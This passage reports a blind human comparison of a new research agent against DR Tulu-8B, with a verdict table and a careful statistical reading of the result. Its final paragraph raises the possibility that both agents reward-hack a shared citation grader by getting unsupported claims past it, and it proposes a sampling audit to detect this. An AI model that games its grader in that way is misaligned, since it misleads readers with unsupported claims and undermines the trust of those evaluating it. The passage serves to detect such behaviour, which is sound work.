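Zhu, Wei and colleagues also had people compare their agent with DR Tulu-8B, an earlier research agent of the same size. Three evaluators judged 30 pairs of reports without knowing which agent had written which. These are the majority verdicts:

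| Quality | New agent better | Tie | DR Tulu better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual support | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Citation quality | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| Overall | 12 | 10 | 8 |

On factual support, the new agent beat DR Tulu in 15 of the 22 pairs that had a winner, or 68%. If the agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 13% of the time. The 95% interval for the new agent's share of wins runs from about 47% to 84%, so the result does not establish an advantage. The new agent could be slightly worse than DR Tulu or much better. Zhu, Wei and colleagues treat the result only as a check on the direction of the automatic results. If the true share of wins were 68% and ties remained as common, the comparison would need about 80 pairs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

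A larger comparison of the same two agents could still miss reward hacking. The new agent's citation reward was adapted from DR Tulu's, so both agents may have learned to exploit the same weaknesses. People could test for this more directly by checking random samples of the claims that the training grader passed, taken from before and after the agent's training. If the share of unsupported claims rose, the agent would have learned to get more bad claims past the grader.
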